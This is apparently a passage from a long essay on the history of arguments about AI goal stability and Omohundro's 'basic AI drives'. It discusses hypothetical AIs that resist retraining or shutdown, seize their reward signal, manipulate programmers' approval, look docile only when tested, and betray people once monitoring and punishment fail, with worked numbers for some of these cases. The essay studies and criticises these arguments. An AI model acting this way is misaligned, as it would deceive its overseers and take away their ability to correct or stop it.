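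Goertzel made the difficulty part of a broader criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2010 and was still working on it fourteen years later. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes goals about how an AI's other goals may change. Some are meant to keep those goals stable, and others only to control how fast they evolve. He uses the contraction mapping theorem, which applies to processes where every step brings different starting points closer together, like the one above with *k* at 0.9. The theorem guarantees that such a process settles down, but not that a real AI's revisions would have this property or would settle on something people want.

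### Many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who posted to SL4 and later to the AGI list, thought both sides had the wrong kind of machine in mind. In an early argument, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) describes losing patience with his son, shouting at him and regretting it. He would switch off the part of himself that produces anger if he could, and he held that this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" and not from another motive. He argued that an AI that understood its own motives could likewise step back from them and decide what it would like to find pleasurable.

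Loosemore then asked what an AI with no built-in motive except curiosity would decide. Some motives, such as making paperclips, might eventually lead it to wipe out all sentient beings. Compassion would limit its later experiments and keep that from happening. He thought the AI, "with no criteria either way", would be slightly inclined towards compassion.

Brian Atkins had already asked where in its software an AI that wants only paperclips would decide to override that goal. Loosemore answered that such an AI lacked self-knowledge, but his own example of a father who regrets shouting at his son does not support him. The father presumably cares about his son, so he is judging one of his motives by another. Bostrom had said in 1999 that people revise their less fundamental values in this way. An AI that inclines towards compassion does have a criterion, even if a weak one.

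Loosemore's later argument, about architecture, is stronger. He contrasted a "goal stack", in which the AI stores a top-level goal as a statement and breaks it into subgoals, with a system whose motives consist of many small influences acting at once. In 2006 he likened the chance of a well-made system of the second kind turning unfriendly to the chance of all the molecules in a gas splitting into two groups and heading for opposite ends of their container. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, from February 2011, he considered a cosmic ray striking the part of the AI that holds its motives. He thought this no more likely to produce new, violent motives than to make a person grow a working third arm.

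Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gives the fullest version. He calls the alternative "swarm relaxation", in which weak constraints link many simple elements. Each element keeps adjusting its state to fit its neighbours better, until the whole system settles into a state that violates as few constraints as possible. No single element has to represent a goal. Suppose such an AI considers making people happy by putting them on a permanent drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. The plan fits the constraint that people should report being happy, but it conflicts with thousands of others about matters such as consent, friendship and work, so the system does not settle on it. Loosemore wrote that nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all swarm relaxation intelligences.

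The gas comparison depends on the constraints failing independently. If an AI has 1,000 constraints and each has a 1% chance of failing independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that half of them do is smaller than one in 10⁷⁰⁰. But if there is also a 1% chance of a single cause that distorts them all, the risk of a general failure is 1%. A cosmic ray would cause an independent fault, but Goertzel worried about a common cause, because an AI that revises its whole mind with slightly faulty judgement may distort every constraint in the same direction, and having a thousand constraints would then be no safer than having one.

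Loosemore's objection is stronger against the idea that an AI would know what to protect. RatioBot has a list it can guard, but a mind made of diffuse constraints has no single item that it could copy into a new design or compare before and after a change. Such a mind may try to keep its values and still lose some of them. Today's large language models are more like this kind of mind than like one driven by a goal stack.

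Such a mind might still try to keep its goals. Few people could list their values, but most would refuse a drug that made them stop caring about their children. The seven billion intelligences that Loosemore counted are also poor evidence against self-preservation, since nearly all of them resist being killed. He could answer that this resistance comes from an evolved instinct that a designer would leave out. But people also look after their health to finish a book or raise a child, and they do not need a goal stack to see that staying alive helps them do it.

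Loosemore had another complaint about the logical kind of AI. Such an AI would know that its knowledge and reasoning can be mistaken, yet in the usual stories it does not care when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is a mistake. He called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thought it incoherent. He predicted that a system built this way would most likely detect the contradiction and modify itself to be safe. Sotala (2015) wrote in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that long discussions had brought him to see an important point in Loosemore's paper.

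The complaint is sound when the AI and its programmers disagree about a fact. But an AI can doubt its reasoning without doubting its goal. Samael's painting machine could believe its programmers when they said red paint was never what they wanted, and still go on painting. Loosemore's conclusion holds for an AI whose goal refers to its programmers' intentions, the kind Yudkowsky tried to design in 2001.

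### Learning what people want

In a 2001 article, Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, proposed that an AI might learn a good goal if nobody can write one down. Simple machines would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. They would do this through reinforcement, which makes a behaviour more likely when a reward follows it, with people's happiness as the reward.

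Yudkowsky objected on SL4 in December 2002 that a machine like this would stop its own goals from changing. In his description, the machine notices that one of its parts changes its goals in response to rewards, and it removes that part for the same reason RatioBot would refuse to edit its list. People who had counted on fixing any faults through further training could no longer do so.

Hibbard (2002) had argued that Yudkowsky was imagining too simple a learner. Any good reinforcement learner has to work out which of its earlier actions earned a later reward, and for this it needs a model of the world. Hibbard thought that reasoning and planning would emerge from that model. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed such a model all along. He was right that having one does not help, since without a model the machine could not foresee that further training would change it.

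But Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on what the machine has learned to want. If it wants the things that earned rewards in the past, it has reason to stop the training. If it wants the reward itself, it will keep the reward system but has reason to seize control of it, which is wireheading. Only a machine that wants what its trainers are trying to teach has reason to leave the training alone. Hibbard was equally critical of the alternative, complaining in *SIAI critique* (2003) that the institute's guidelines for Friendly AI relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining rigorous standards for them.

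Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal in a draft book chapter as an example of what not to do. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that valued smiles would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard thought this was absurd, because a machine able to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that an AI could tell two things apart, but argued that this is different from sorting them into the categories someone else had in mind. In his example, programmers train an AI on pictures of three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. It later encounters pictures of smiley faces, galaxies and tiny factories. Nothing in the new pictures shows whether smiley faces belong with the smiles. How the AI classifies them depends on how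 it sorted the old pictures, which the programmers may not know. Yudkowsky referred to a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if given the same photographs.

Timing makes the problem worse. As Yudkowsky had explained a few days earlier, a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its programmers have no chance to correct it for doing so. Once it can, the vast number of tiny smiles it can produce far outweighs its programmers' frowns.

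The AI's goal never changes in this story, but its programmers would think it had, after years in which it had only made people happy. Human goals also stayed the same in an example that a subscriber called Zero Powers had given Yudkowsky in 2002. Zero Powers argued that human genes had failed to keep control of human goals, because people now have sex while avoiding children. But evolution never gave people the goal of spreading their genes. It gave them a desire for sex, which usually led to children until contraception became available.

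Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on agreeing about categories, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine can learn to agree with them. By 2004 he had replaced the fixed values with two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded by people's agreement. The other learns how to make people happy. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might then count as agreement. Hibbard (2006) replied that the human consensus on such cases is very clear, and that an AI would learn it.

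Hibbard was right about what an AI could learn, and Yudkowsky did not deny it. They disagreed about whether the AI would act on what it had learned about people's categories or pursue whatever produced its reward. Hibbard's design aims at the former, but he did not explain how to keep the AI from producing the signs of agreement by other means. He did propose further precautions, such as having the AI count dead people as maximally unhappy so that it has no reason to kill unhappy ones. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought that "more likely" was about the best anyone could achieve.

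Loosemore took Hibbard's side in 2014. He noted that Yudkowsky himself had recommended code that checks the AI's goals against its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky had also warned that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why an AI that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. It would not do so if the requirement to consult covered every action and the AI interpreted it as its programmers did. But an AI whose goal is to get their approval has no such requirement, and altering their brains may be the surest way to get it.

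Hibbard's work moved towards Yudkowsky's concerns. His list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a 2012 piece, "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", and a paper from the same year that defines an agent's goal in terms of the agent's model of the world, so that the agent has no reason to deceive itself about its success. That December he became a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute.

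### What gets copied

Even if every AI kept its goals perfectly, the goals common among AIs could still change. If some AIs copy themselves more often than others, their goals will become common, whatever those goals are. This can happen without any AI reasoning that survival is useful, and it could even give machines the survival instinct that Harris had said they would lack.

Hanson was already applying this kind of reasoning to the future in the summer of 1998. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney (1998) cited him while considering whether people can predict anything about minds far beyond their own. Finney pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing about people but correctly treats them as large animals to avoid. He thought Hanson's principles of selection might similarly let people predict some of what posthumans would do.

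Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about this during their dispute over fundamental values. Bostrom mentioned that selection pressures might lead to selfish AIs that were indifferent to human welfare. On 28 February 1999 Yudkowsky asked who would be "dumb enough" to create an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete with its own children. He said he would not give his AIs goals that referred to themselves, so they would not compete and no such values would evolve. Bostrom replied the next day that he suspected many people would create such an AI, and that even if nobody did, such a mindset could evolve "if there were heritable variation".

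Heritable variation means differences that copies inherit. Suppose that one AI in a million has a variation that makes it produce 10% more copies per generation than the others, and that the copies inherit it. If *pₙ* is the variant's share of the population after *n* generations, then

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 1.1^n \, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The ratio of variants to other AIs grows by 10% in each generation.

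| Generation | Variant's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 194 | 99% |

Hardly anyone would notice the variant during its first hundred generations. It would take over in about two centuries if a generation lasts a year, or in about six and a half months if a generation lasts a day. A single new variant may also die out by chance. If the number of copies that each AI leaves varies at random in the simplest way, a lone variant with this advantage has only about a one in six chance of establishing itself, but a large population would keep producing new variants.

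Yudkowsky's reply does not answer this argument, because the variants can compete without wanting to, as trees compete for light. Selection requires only copying, inherited differences, and some effect of those differences on how many copies there are.

He made a better reply to Goertzel in January 2001, arguing that a Friendly AI might see no reason to copy itself. If it did, it could check that its copies were Friendly too, and if it could foresee ruthless competition, it would regard copying itself as unFriendly. In the model, the variants die out even if the AIs find and remove only one in ten of them in each generation. Removing a fraction *c* lowers the variant's advantage from 1.1 to 1.1(1 − *c*), which is less than 1 when *c* is above about 9%. But inspection also selects for variants that are harder to detect, so the fraction that the AIs find may fall over time.

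Goertzel thought the variation would come from the AIs' own caution. He imagined "AI #74" considering a change that might make it more intelligent. It cannot predict all the effects and does not want to risk damaging itself, so it makes a clone with the change and watches what happens. Goertzel also argued that AIs with the same goal might still compete. If several want to create as much knowledge as possible but disagree about how, each has reason to want the available computers for its own method, even if it has no hostility towards the others.

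In a discussion on the Extropians list in January 2002, Dai expected superintelligences to settle on their goals, because deliberate design would matter more than selection. Ken Clements replied in *Stablity of SIs* (2002) that control over one's own design might itself cause instability. Removing one's limitations could be so addictive that any mind able to do it would have to, and he found it hard to believe that a superintelligence would decide to stay as it was. His argument is a guess about what superintelligences would enjoy, but it shows that replacing selection with design does not by itself make goals stable.

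Bostrom developed his remark in "The Future of Human Evolution", an essay he had left half-written since 2001 and announced on SL4 in 2004. He worried about a future in which minds can copy and edit themselves freely. Humour, love, art and games take time and resources, so minds that kept them might be outcompeted by minds that only worked. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced civilisation that contained nothing worth having. His remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, strong enough to prevent such competition or change what it rewards.

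In the discussion that followed, Sebastian Hagen doubted that efficiency would matter so much. He thought two civilisations were very unlikely to reach superintelligence at about the same time, so the first would be free to enjoy itself. Michael Wilson (2004) replied that the danger was competition between minds within one civilisation, and that even a "Sysop", the list's name for an AI that stops minds from harming one another, would leave them other ways to compete. Once somebody had dealt with competition, though, Wilson saw no need to hurry and no harm in being less efficient.

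A singleton can solve the problem of drift only if its own goals remain stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that this is feasible. A digital system can store a detailed description of its goals in many places and correct copying errors, so AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. This is a strong reply to the idea that copies must gradually diverge. However, the institution must also be powerful enough to keep rivals with other goals from displacing it, and stability does not ensure that its goals are good.

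Dan Hendrycks revived the selection argument in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The AIs he describes do not have to copy themselves, because companies and armed forces do it for them. Organisations that hand more decisions to AI, and choose systems that are better at gaining money or influence, will tend to outperform more cautious rivals, which then have to follow. Hendrycks argues that over time this favours AIs that are selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense. This makes it easier to answer Yudkowsky's question about who would be dumb enough to build such AIs, because developers who only want to keep up can produce them without intending to. Drexler's point that training selects parameters and not whole organisms does not apply here, since Hendrycks is mainly concerned with which finished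 systems people use and imitate.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare AI development with animal domestication. Dogs evolved too, but people chose which ones to breed and favoured the friendly and obedient. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, even a fiercely competitive market may reward docility. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves could be very dangerous. But the comparison has a limit even while people still supervise AIs, because breeders can select only for the behaviour they see. People will copy an AI that is docile only when tested as readily as one that is always docile.

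## What did Omohundro add in 2007 and 2008?

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to cite the argument that an AI would protect itself and its goals had only an e-mail or the book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. Stephen Omohundro then wrote two papers that scholars could cite instead. He came to the subject through faulty software. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he recalled that fifteen researchers and graduate students had examined about 30 lines of code over some six months before anyone noticed a bug. He concluded that people should not be writing software. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on programs that would understand and improve themselves, and he wanted to know how such programs would behave.

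Omohundro presented the first paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference that Yudkowsky's institute held for about 1,000 people. He put the second, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), on his website that November. On 3 March 2008, he had ten minutes to present it at a workshop in Memphis after the First AGI Conference. Goertzel co-edited the proceedings that included the paper.

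In both papers, Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI, whatever it starts out as, will come to act like the rational agent of economics textbooks. He also argues that such an agent, regardless of its goal, will almost always have reason to improve itself, protect its goal, stay in operation and gather resources.

### Losing money in a circle

The first part relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which later economists and statisticians extended to bets where nobody knows the objective odds. The theorem starts from axioms about preferences. Omohundro saw that an AI with a messy history need not obey them, so he asked what an AI would lose by breaking them. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he calls anything that uses up an agent's resources, with no benefit from the agent's own point of view, a "vulnerability".

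His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose it will pay $5 for any move to a place it likes better. A taxi driver can take it round the loop for $15 and leave it where it began. If it starts in Palo Alto with $300, it will go round 20 times and end up in Palo Alto with nothing. Economists call this a money pump. No utility function over the three cities fits the agent, because it would have to satisfy

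$$U(\text{Palo Alto}) < U(\text{San Francisco}) < U(\text{Berkeley}) < U(\text{Palo Alto})$$

and no number is smaller than itself.

An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money too. Suppose an agent thinks each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever horse wins. By the theorem, an agent that can't be exploited in either way acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

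Omohundro also had to explain why an AI would remove its vulnerabilities. He remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution removes weaknesses only in situations that arise, and birds did not evolve among shiny bumpers. A self-improving AI, however, can search its own design for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

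This is a good reason for an AI to want to be more consistent, but not necessarily fully consistent. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh discuss the difference in *AI prediction case study 5*, from their paper for the 2012 AGI conference. People have inconsistent preferences and lose money on extended warranties, but they rarely let anyone exploit them repeatedly. An agent may also think it dangerous to become a maximiser, because a maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. Suppose an AI loses $15 a year to money pumps, and rewriting itself carries a 1% risk of losing something it values at $10,000. The expected cost of the rewrite is $100, so it would take nearly seven years to pay for itself.

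Armstrong and his co-authors considered it nearly certain that AIs of no special design could develop Omohundro's drives, but they thought further assumptions were needed to say that such AIs very likely would. They used people as a test, since many people do not try to become more rational and some give up mental ability for other pleasures. A commenter answered that a rational agent would give up a means to get something it wants for its own sake. That reply is fair, but it also shows how hard it is to find behaviour that would count against the theory.

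Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. If the agent in the taxi enjoys being driven around the Bay Area, its $15 buys something it wants. Calling the trip a loss requires already knowing what the agent cares about, and the theorem puts no limit on that. An agent that wants only to be switched off can have consistent preferences. The axioms therefore do not imply that an agent will protect itself or do any of the other things on Omohundro's list.

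### What each drive needs

The extra premises are easiest to see in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where Omohundro states each drive as an if-then sentence with two conditions. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once you are turned off, then you should try not to be turned off. The second condition is a fact about the agent's situation and does not follow from the agent having consistent preferences.

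| What the agent does | What this requires besides consistent preferences |
|---|---|
| Improves itself | It can change its own design, roughly predict the result, and run long enough to recover the cost |
| Protects its utility function | It foresees that its later choices depend on the function, and the change brings no other benefit |
| Guards against counterfeit success | Its utility function scores events in the world and not its own record of them |
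| Protects itself | Its goal does better if it keeps running, and it can influence whether it does |
| Gathers resources | More resources help with its goal and are worth the cost of getting them |

Self-improvement comes first in the argument because a better algorithm improves everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose a chess program wins 10 games a day and could stop playing for 10 days to rewrite itself, which would raise its wins to 10.5 a day. It would miss 100 wins during the rewrite. With 1,000 days left to run, it would gain 495 wins over the remaining 990 days, so it should go ahead. With 100 days left, it would gain only 45, so it should keep playing.

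Omohundro thought that forbidding an AI to improve itself was hopeless. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his Memphis presentation, he imagines programmers who give an AI a revulsion to changing its own code. The AI might build another program to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of its existing code and change only that layer. His argument assumes that the revulsion is an obstacle to the AI's goals. If the programmers managed to make the revulsion part of the AI's utility function and extend it to such workarounds, the AI would have no reason to evade it.

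Omohundro's discussion of machines that fake success resembles what Yudkowsky wrote about wireheading in 2001. A chess machine whose goal is to raise its own count of wins can change the count without playing, but one whose goal is to win actual games has no reason to do so. Both goals are consistent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other, and the outcome depends on which goal the designers write.

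Omohundro overstated the case for self-protection. He told the Summit audience that for most agents a future in which they die has the lowest possible utility. In the same talk, he gave the total number of games a program wins as an example of a utility function. A program that wins 40 games before someone switches it off scores higher than one that runs for years and wins 30. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also lists, among its "pathological cases", an agent that gives way to a more capable one with the same goal, a case Yudkowsky had raised with den Otter in 1999.

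In the Summit talk, Omohundro used a chess machine to illustrate the drive to acquire resources. He warned that someone might set out to build one and find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because most of the matter and energy is in space. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, objected that a chess program searches only through the possible moves of a game. That is true of existing chess programs, but Omohundro was describing "sufficiently powerful" systems that can plan actions in the wider world.

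### When an agent should change its goal

Omohundro's basic argument for goal preservation is the one Samael had made about the painting machine in 1998. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist tries to turn a book-loving agent into a book burner. Omohundro added that AIs would lock copies of their utility functions away in safe places.

He allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. An agent might value the stored function itself. For example, if its utility is the total time that function reads zero, the agent should overwrite it with zeros. The function may also take up a lot of memory. If RatioBot's list had a billion lines about screens it expected never to see, it could delete them and use the memory for planning.

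Omohundro credited the third exception to Carl Shulman, who later worked with Yudkowsky's institute. In a conflict, an agent may gain by making itself value revenge and letting its opponent see the change. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and a rival can take 40 of them. If the agent hit back, it would lose another 10 and the rival would lose 50. An agent that values only its resources won't hit back after being robbed, because it would rather have 60 units than 50. A rival who knows this will rob it. If the agent visibly rewrites itself to value revenge, the rival can expect to gain 40 and lose 50, and will probably leave it alone. The agent then keeps all 100 units, which is also better by its original values. If the rival would otherwise be certain to rob it, the rewrite is worth making as long as the chance that it fails to deter the rival is below 80%.

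The earlier proof that RatioBot should keep its list assumed that an edit affects the world only through what the robot does later. The three exceptions break that assumption. In the first, the edit itself is valuable; in the second, it frees memory; and in the third, it changes what somebody else does. Bostrom's "mind-scan situation" of 1999 was probably a case of the third kind. Omohundro called all three "odd cases", which seems right for the first two, but the third, Shulman's, could be common among AIs that can inspect one another's code.

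### The Gandhi pill

Yudkowsky made the same argument without any economics. In a book chapter he was drafting in 2006, he wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that people not die. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, contains the better-known version, in which Gandhi does not want to kill people and so would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. They argue that most utility functions should likewise be stable, "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications".

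The story shows that the argument for goal preservation does not depend on the expected-utility theorem. Gandhi only has to know what the pill does and judge it by what he wants today. He does not have to assign a number to every outcome or be immune to money pumps. The condition that predictions be correct also excludes the accidents that worried Goertzel, in which an AI loses its goal through a change it has misunderstood.

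The pill can mislead as a teaching example because readers admire Gandhi's values and may think he refuses because he is good. Samael's machine would refuse a pill that removed its goal of painting things red, for the same reason Gandhi does. As in Shulman's exception, Gandhi might also have reason to take the pill. If someone credibly threatened to kill a thousand people unless he took it, and he expected to kill at most one person afterwards, taking it might better serve his wish that people not be killed.

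### Is "drive" the right word?

Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a drive need not involve any feeling. An agent may have goals that go against a drive, but it then achieves less of its other goals.

Hibbard thought Omohundro's "drives" were neither drives nor goals. He preferred "unintended instrumental actions", meaning things an AI does because they serve its goal, although its designers never planned them. Bostrom found Omohundro's term short and evocative but worried that it suggested an urge like hunger. They had a point, since the word blurs the difference between an instinct and a subgoal. Omohundro encouraged the confusion by warning of "an obsessive paranoid sociopath". He later recalled that audience members stood up, red in the face, to object, and that people complained he was treating machines as human.

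But "drive" conveys, as Hibbard's phrase does not, that designers will get this behaviour if they do nothing to prevent it. Preventing it can be difficult. Omohundro had proposed a utility function that included a goal of shutting down after a set time. According to Peter (2008), in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Shulman found a flaw in it involving a small chance that physics is not what it appears to be. Suppose an AI assigns a one in a billion chance to physics that would let it achieve a trillion times more than usual. In its calculation, that possibility counts for 1,000 times as much as an ordinary success, so it could dominate the AI's plans despite the time limit. Peter also reports that Shulman's criticism helped persuade Omohundro to largely stop trying to build intelligent software.

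### Would rational AIs fight or trade?

The economist's rational agent (*Homo economicus*) also appeared in a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's forecasts treated AIs as "little black boxes" similar to humans, when the important question was what happens once someone opens the boxes and changes the designs. *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (Hanson, 2008) was Hanson's reply on 9 December, and it did not mention Omohundro. He found the complaint odd, because people usually accuse economists of assuming too little humanity. The agents in standard models are selfish, know everything and never make mistakes, so economists usually cannot tell whether they are people or AIs. Hanson was willing to add that AIs could copy themselves, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds or reveal their inner workings to prove that they would keep a promise.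 He thought that even completely selfish agents could sustain a global economy, with somewhat more spending on policing.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would resemble economic agents more closely than people do, but he thought Hanson's models left out AIs that could enlarge and redesign their own minds. He accepted that such AIs could cooperate with one another, and feared they would do it well enough to cut humans out of their legal system. Another commenter doubted that people could rely on their existing property rights to survive among superintelligent machines.

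Omohundro and Hanson began with much the same agent, but Omohundro concluded that it would act like a sociopath, while Hanson concluded that it would be a trading partner. The theorem does not establish which outcome to expect, because it does not cover how strong the agent is or what others will do to it. Omohundro also expected AIs to want a sort of constitutional protection for property, and suggested that a weak AI could scramble its stored energy so that a stronger one would gain more by trading with it than by robbing it.

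Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI cooperates or fights depends on what it expects to gain from each. If it would get 30 units by cooperating, 100 by winning a conflict and nothing by losing one, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 30%. An AI that is unsure of winning therefore has less reason to fight, as well as being less likely to succeed. Better terms for cooperation would raise the threshold, but they would hardly affect an AI powerful enough to be almost certain of victory.

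### What was new

Very little on Omohundro's list of drives was new. Clemmensen had argued in 1996 and 1998 that intelligence and computing power are useful for almost any goal, Samael had covered goal preservation, and den Otter and Yudkowsky had debated survival in 1999. By 2001 Yudkowsky had brought most of this together under the name "convergent subgoals".

Omohundro relied on economists and mathematicians, and neither of his papers appears to cite a post from the lists. But he had contact with people who had been on the lists. He sat on the advisory board of Yudkowsky's institute, and at the Summit he was on a panel with Voss, who had raised the question of an AI's preassigned goals on the Extropians list in August 1996. In *The Basic AI Drives* he thanks Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Shulman for discussing the ideas. He very probably knew some version of the earlier argument, though these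 contacts do not show that he had read the posts.

Omohundro's main addition was a reason to expect AIs of many designs to become utility maximisers. Bostrom had given RatioBot a list of numbers, whereas Omohundro tried to explain why a machine without such a list would acquire one. He also set out the exceptions to goal preservation more clearly than anyone on the mailing lists had, and put the whole argument into a form that researchers outside those circles could follow. Within weeks of the Memphis talk, Peter wrote that the main concerns resembled Yudkowsky's, but that Omohundro's argument was better organised, was more likely to convince mainstream researchers, and did not depend on claims about how fast AI would take off. Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited Omohundro's two papers, and none of the mailing-list posts, to support the claim that an AI might have other uses for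 the resources people live on.

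## What did critics say next, and how did Bostrom narrow the claim?

Omohundro treated the subgoals that most AIs would share as a danger to design against. Some people who discussed his papers on blogs were more optimistic. They suggested that if nearly every intelligent agent would want the same things, those things might be worth wanting for their own sake, or might include cooperation.

### Universal instrumental values

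Roko Mijic, a regular commenter on Overcoming Bias, called the shared subgoals "universal instrumental values". In 2008 he proposed on his blog that people adopt as final goals whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as subgoals. He thought this was more objective than a list of things humans happen to like.

Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Invisible Frameworks* on 22 August that the proposal confuses means with ends. Almost any agent will find travel useful, for example to get chocolate or reach a dinner party, but someone who made travel a final goal would drive around with no destination. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, driving to the shop has a 90% chance of getting it, and walking has a 95% chance. Walking is better, at 0.95 against 0.9. If driving also counts as worth 0.9 for its own sake, which Yudkowsky called double-counting, the drive scores 1.8 and beats walking, and driving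 in circles scores 0.9 without any chocolate.

He also suspected that Roko had picked the examples by taste. Roko's list included creativity, which people admire, but not driving a car. In the comments, Marcello suggested a harsher example, "destroying all other agents with potentially different optimization criteria", which looks useful for nearly any goal but is plainly wrong. Another commenter answered that real animals rarely do this because killing every rival is not worth it. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't answer the moral objection, because killing rivals would still follow from Roko's rule if it became worthwhile.

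Yudkowsky mainly objected that "most agents do X" is a reason to value X only for someone who already cares what most agents do. A paperclip maximiser could accept that most agents do X and still go on making paperclips. His own 1999 attempt to derive a goal from a blank slate had a similar gap.

A commenter named Carl, probably Shulman, had raised a further problem on Roko's blog. An agent that wants as much suffering as possible and one that wants as much pleasure as possible both find power useful, but each wants power for itself and would rather the other had none. Roko replied that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. With that restriction, the claim about subgoals survives Carl's objection but loses most of its moral appeal, because agents that all want the same resources for themselves have a reason to fight each other.

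Roko later conceded that most of the criticism was correct. He decided that objective morality was nonsense, though he thought one could probably still pick out an objectively special set of values, "but quite frankly, who cares?" He said he had never wanted to put the idea into an AI and had been trying to express a theme in transhumanist thought that he might call "techno-worship".

Richard Hollerith, another commenter, had proposed "goal system zero", in which an AI makes itself more secure and improves its model of reality, probably by sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Tim Tyler, who wrote essays and made videos about machine intelligence, thought that evolution already had a goal of this kind, which he called "God's utility function". In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tyler accepts that an AI could have practically any goal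 and keep it. But he warns that an AI built to look after humans would be handicapped, as Superman is when a villain exploits his feelings for people, and might lose if it met aliens whose goals were less encumbered.

How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap. An AI that kept one solar system for humans and used the rest of the galaxy to defend itself would give up less than a billionth of the stars. It could also look after people on Earth while sending probes elsewhere, so Tyler's worry that humans travel badly and would keep it at home doesn't hold. Even a large handicap would be a reason to leave humans out only if one valued winning above what the winner does afterwards, which was Roko's mistake.

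### Would it pay an AI to be kind?

Mark Waser thought that Omohundro's list should have included cooperation. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, presented at a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2008, Waser (2008) answered the warning that AIs would behave like sociopaths by citing humans as a counterexample. Waser (2014) later summarised his argument in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, writing that any intelligence with enough foresight will see that ignoring other people's interests works only briefly, until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Cooperation is therefore useful for almost any goal, just as survival is. He later put "community" on his own list of shared subgoals, beside self-improvement and self-protection.

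The argument is sound as long as people can defeat the AI. Suppose an AI would gain 20 units by betraying people and lose 100 if they punished it. Betrayal is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below 20%. A machine that its owners can watch and unplug faces a much higher chance than that, so it will behave, but it may not if it has a thousand hidden copies.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, made this reply at a philosophy conference. They considered three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder: kindness might serve its other goals, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these was both likely and sufficient unless designers worked to bring it about. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports from a talk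 by Joshua Fox that kindness that serves other goals depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the AI, and that people may be unable to do this with a superintelligence. Forste's 1996 case for cooperation likewise held only as long as people remained useful.

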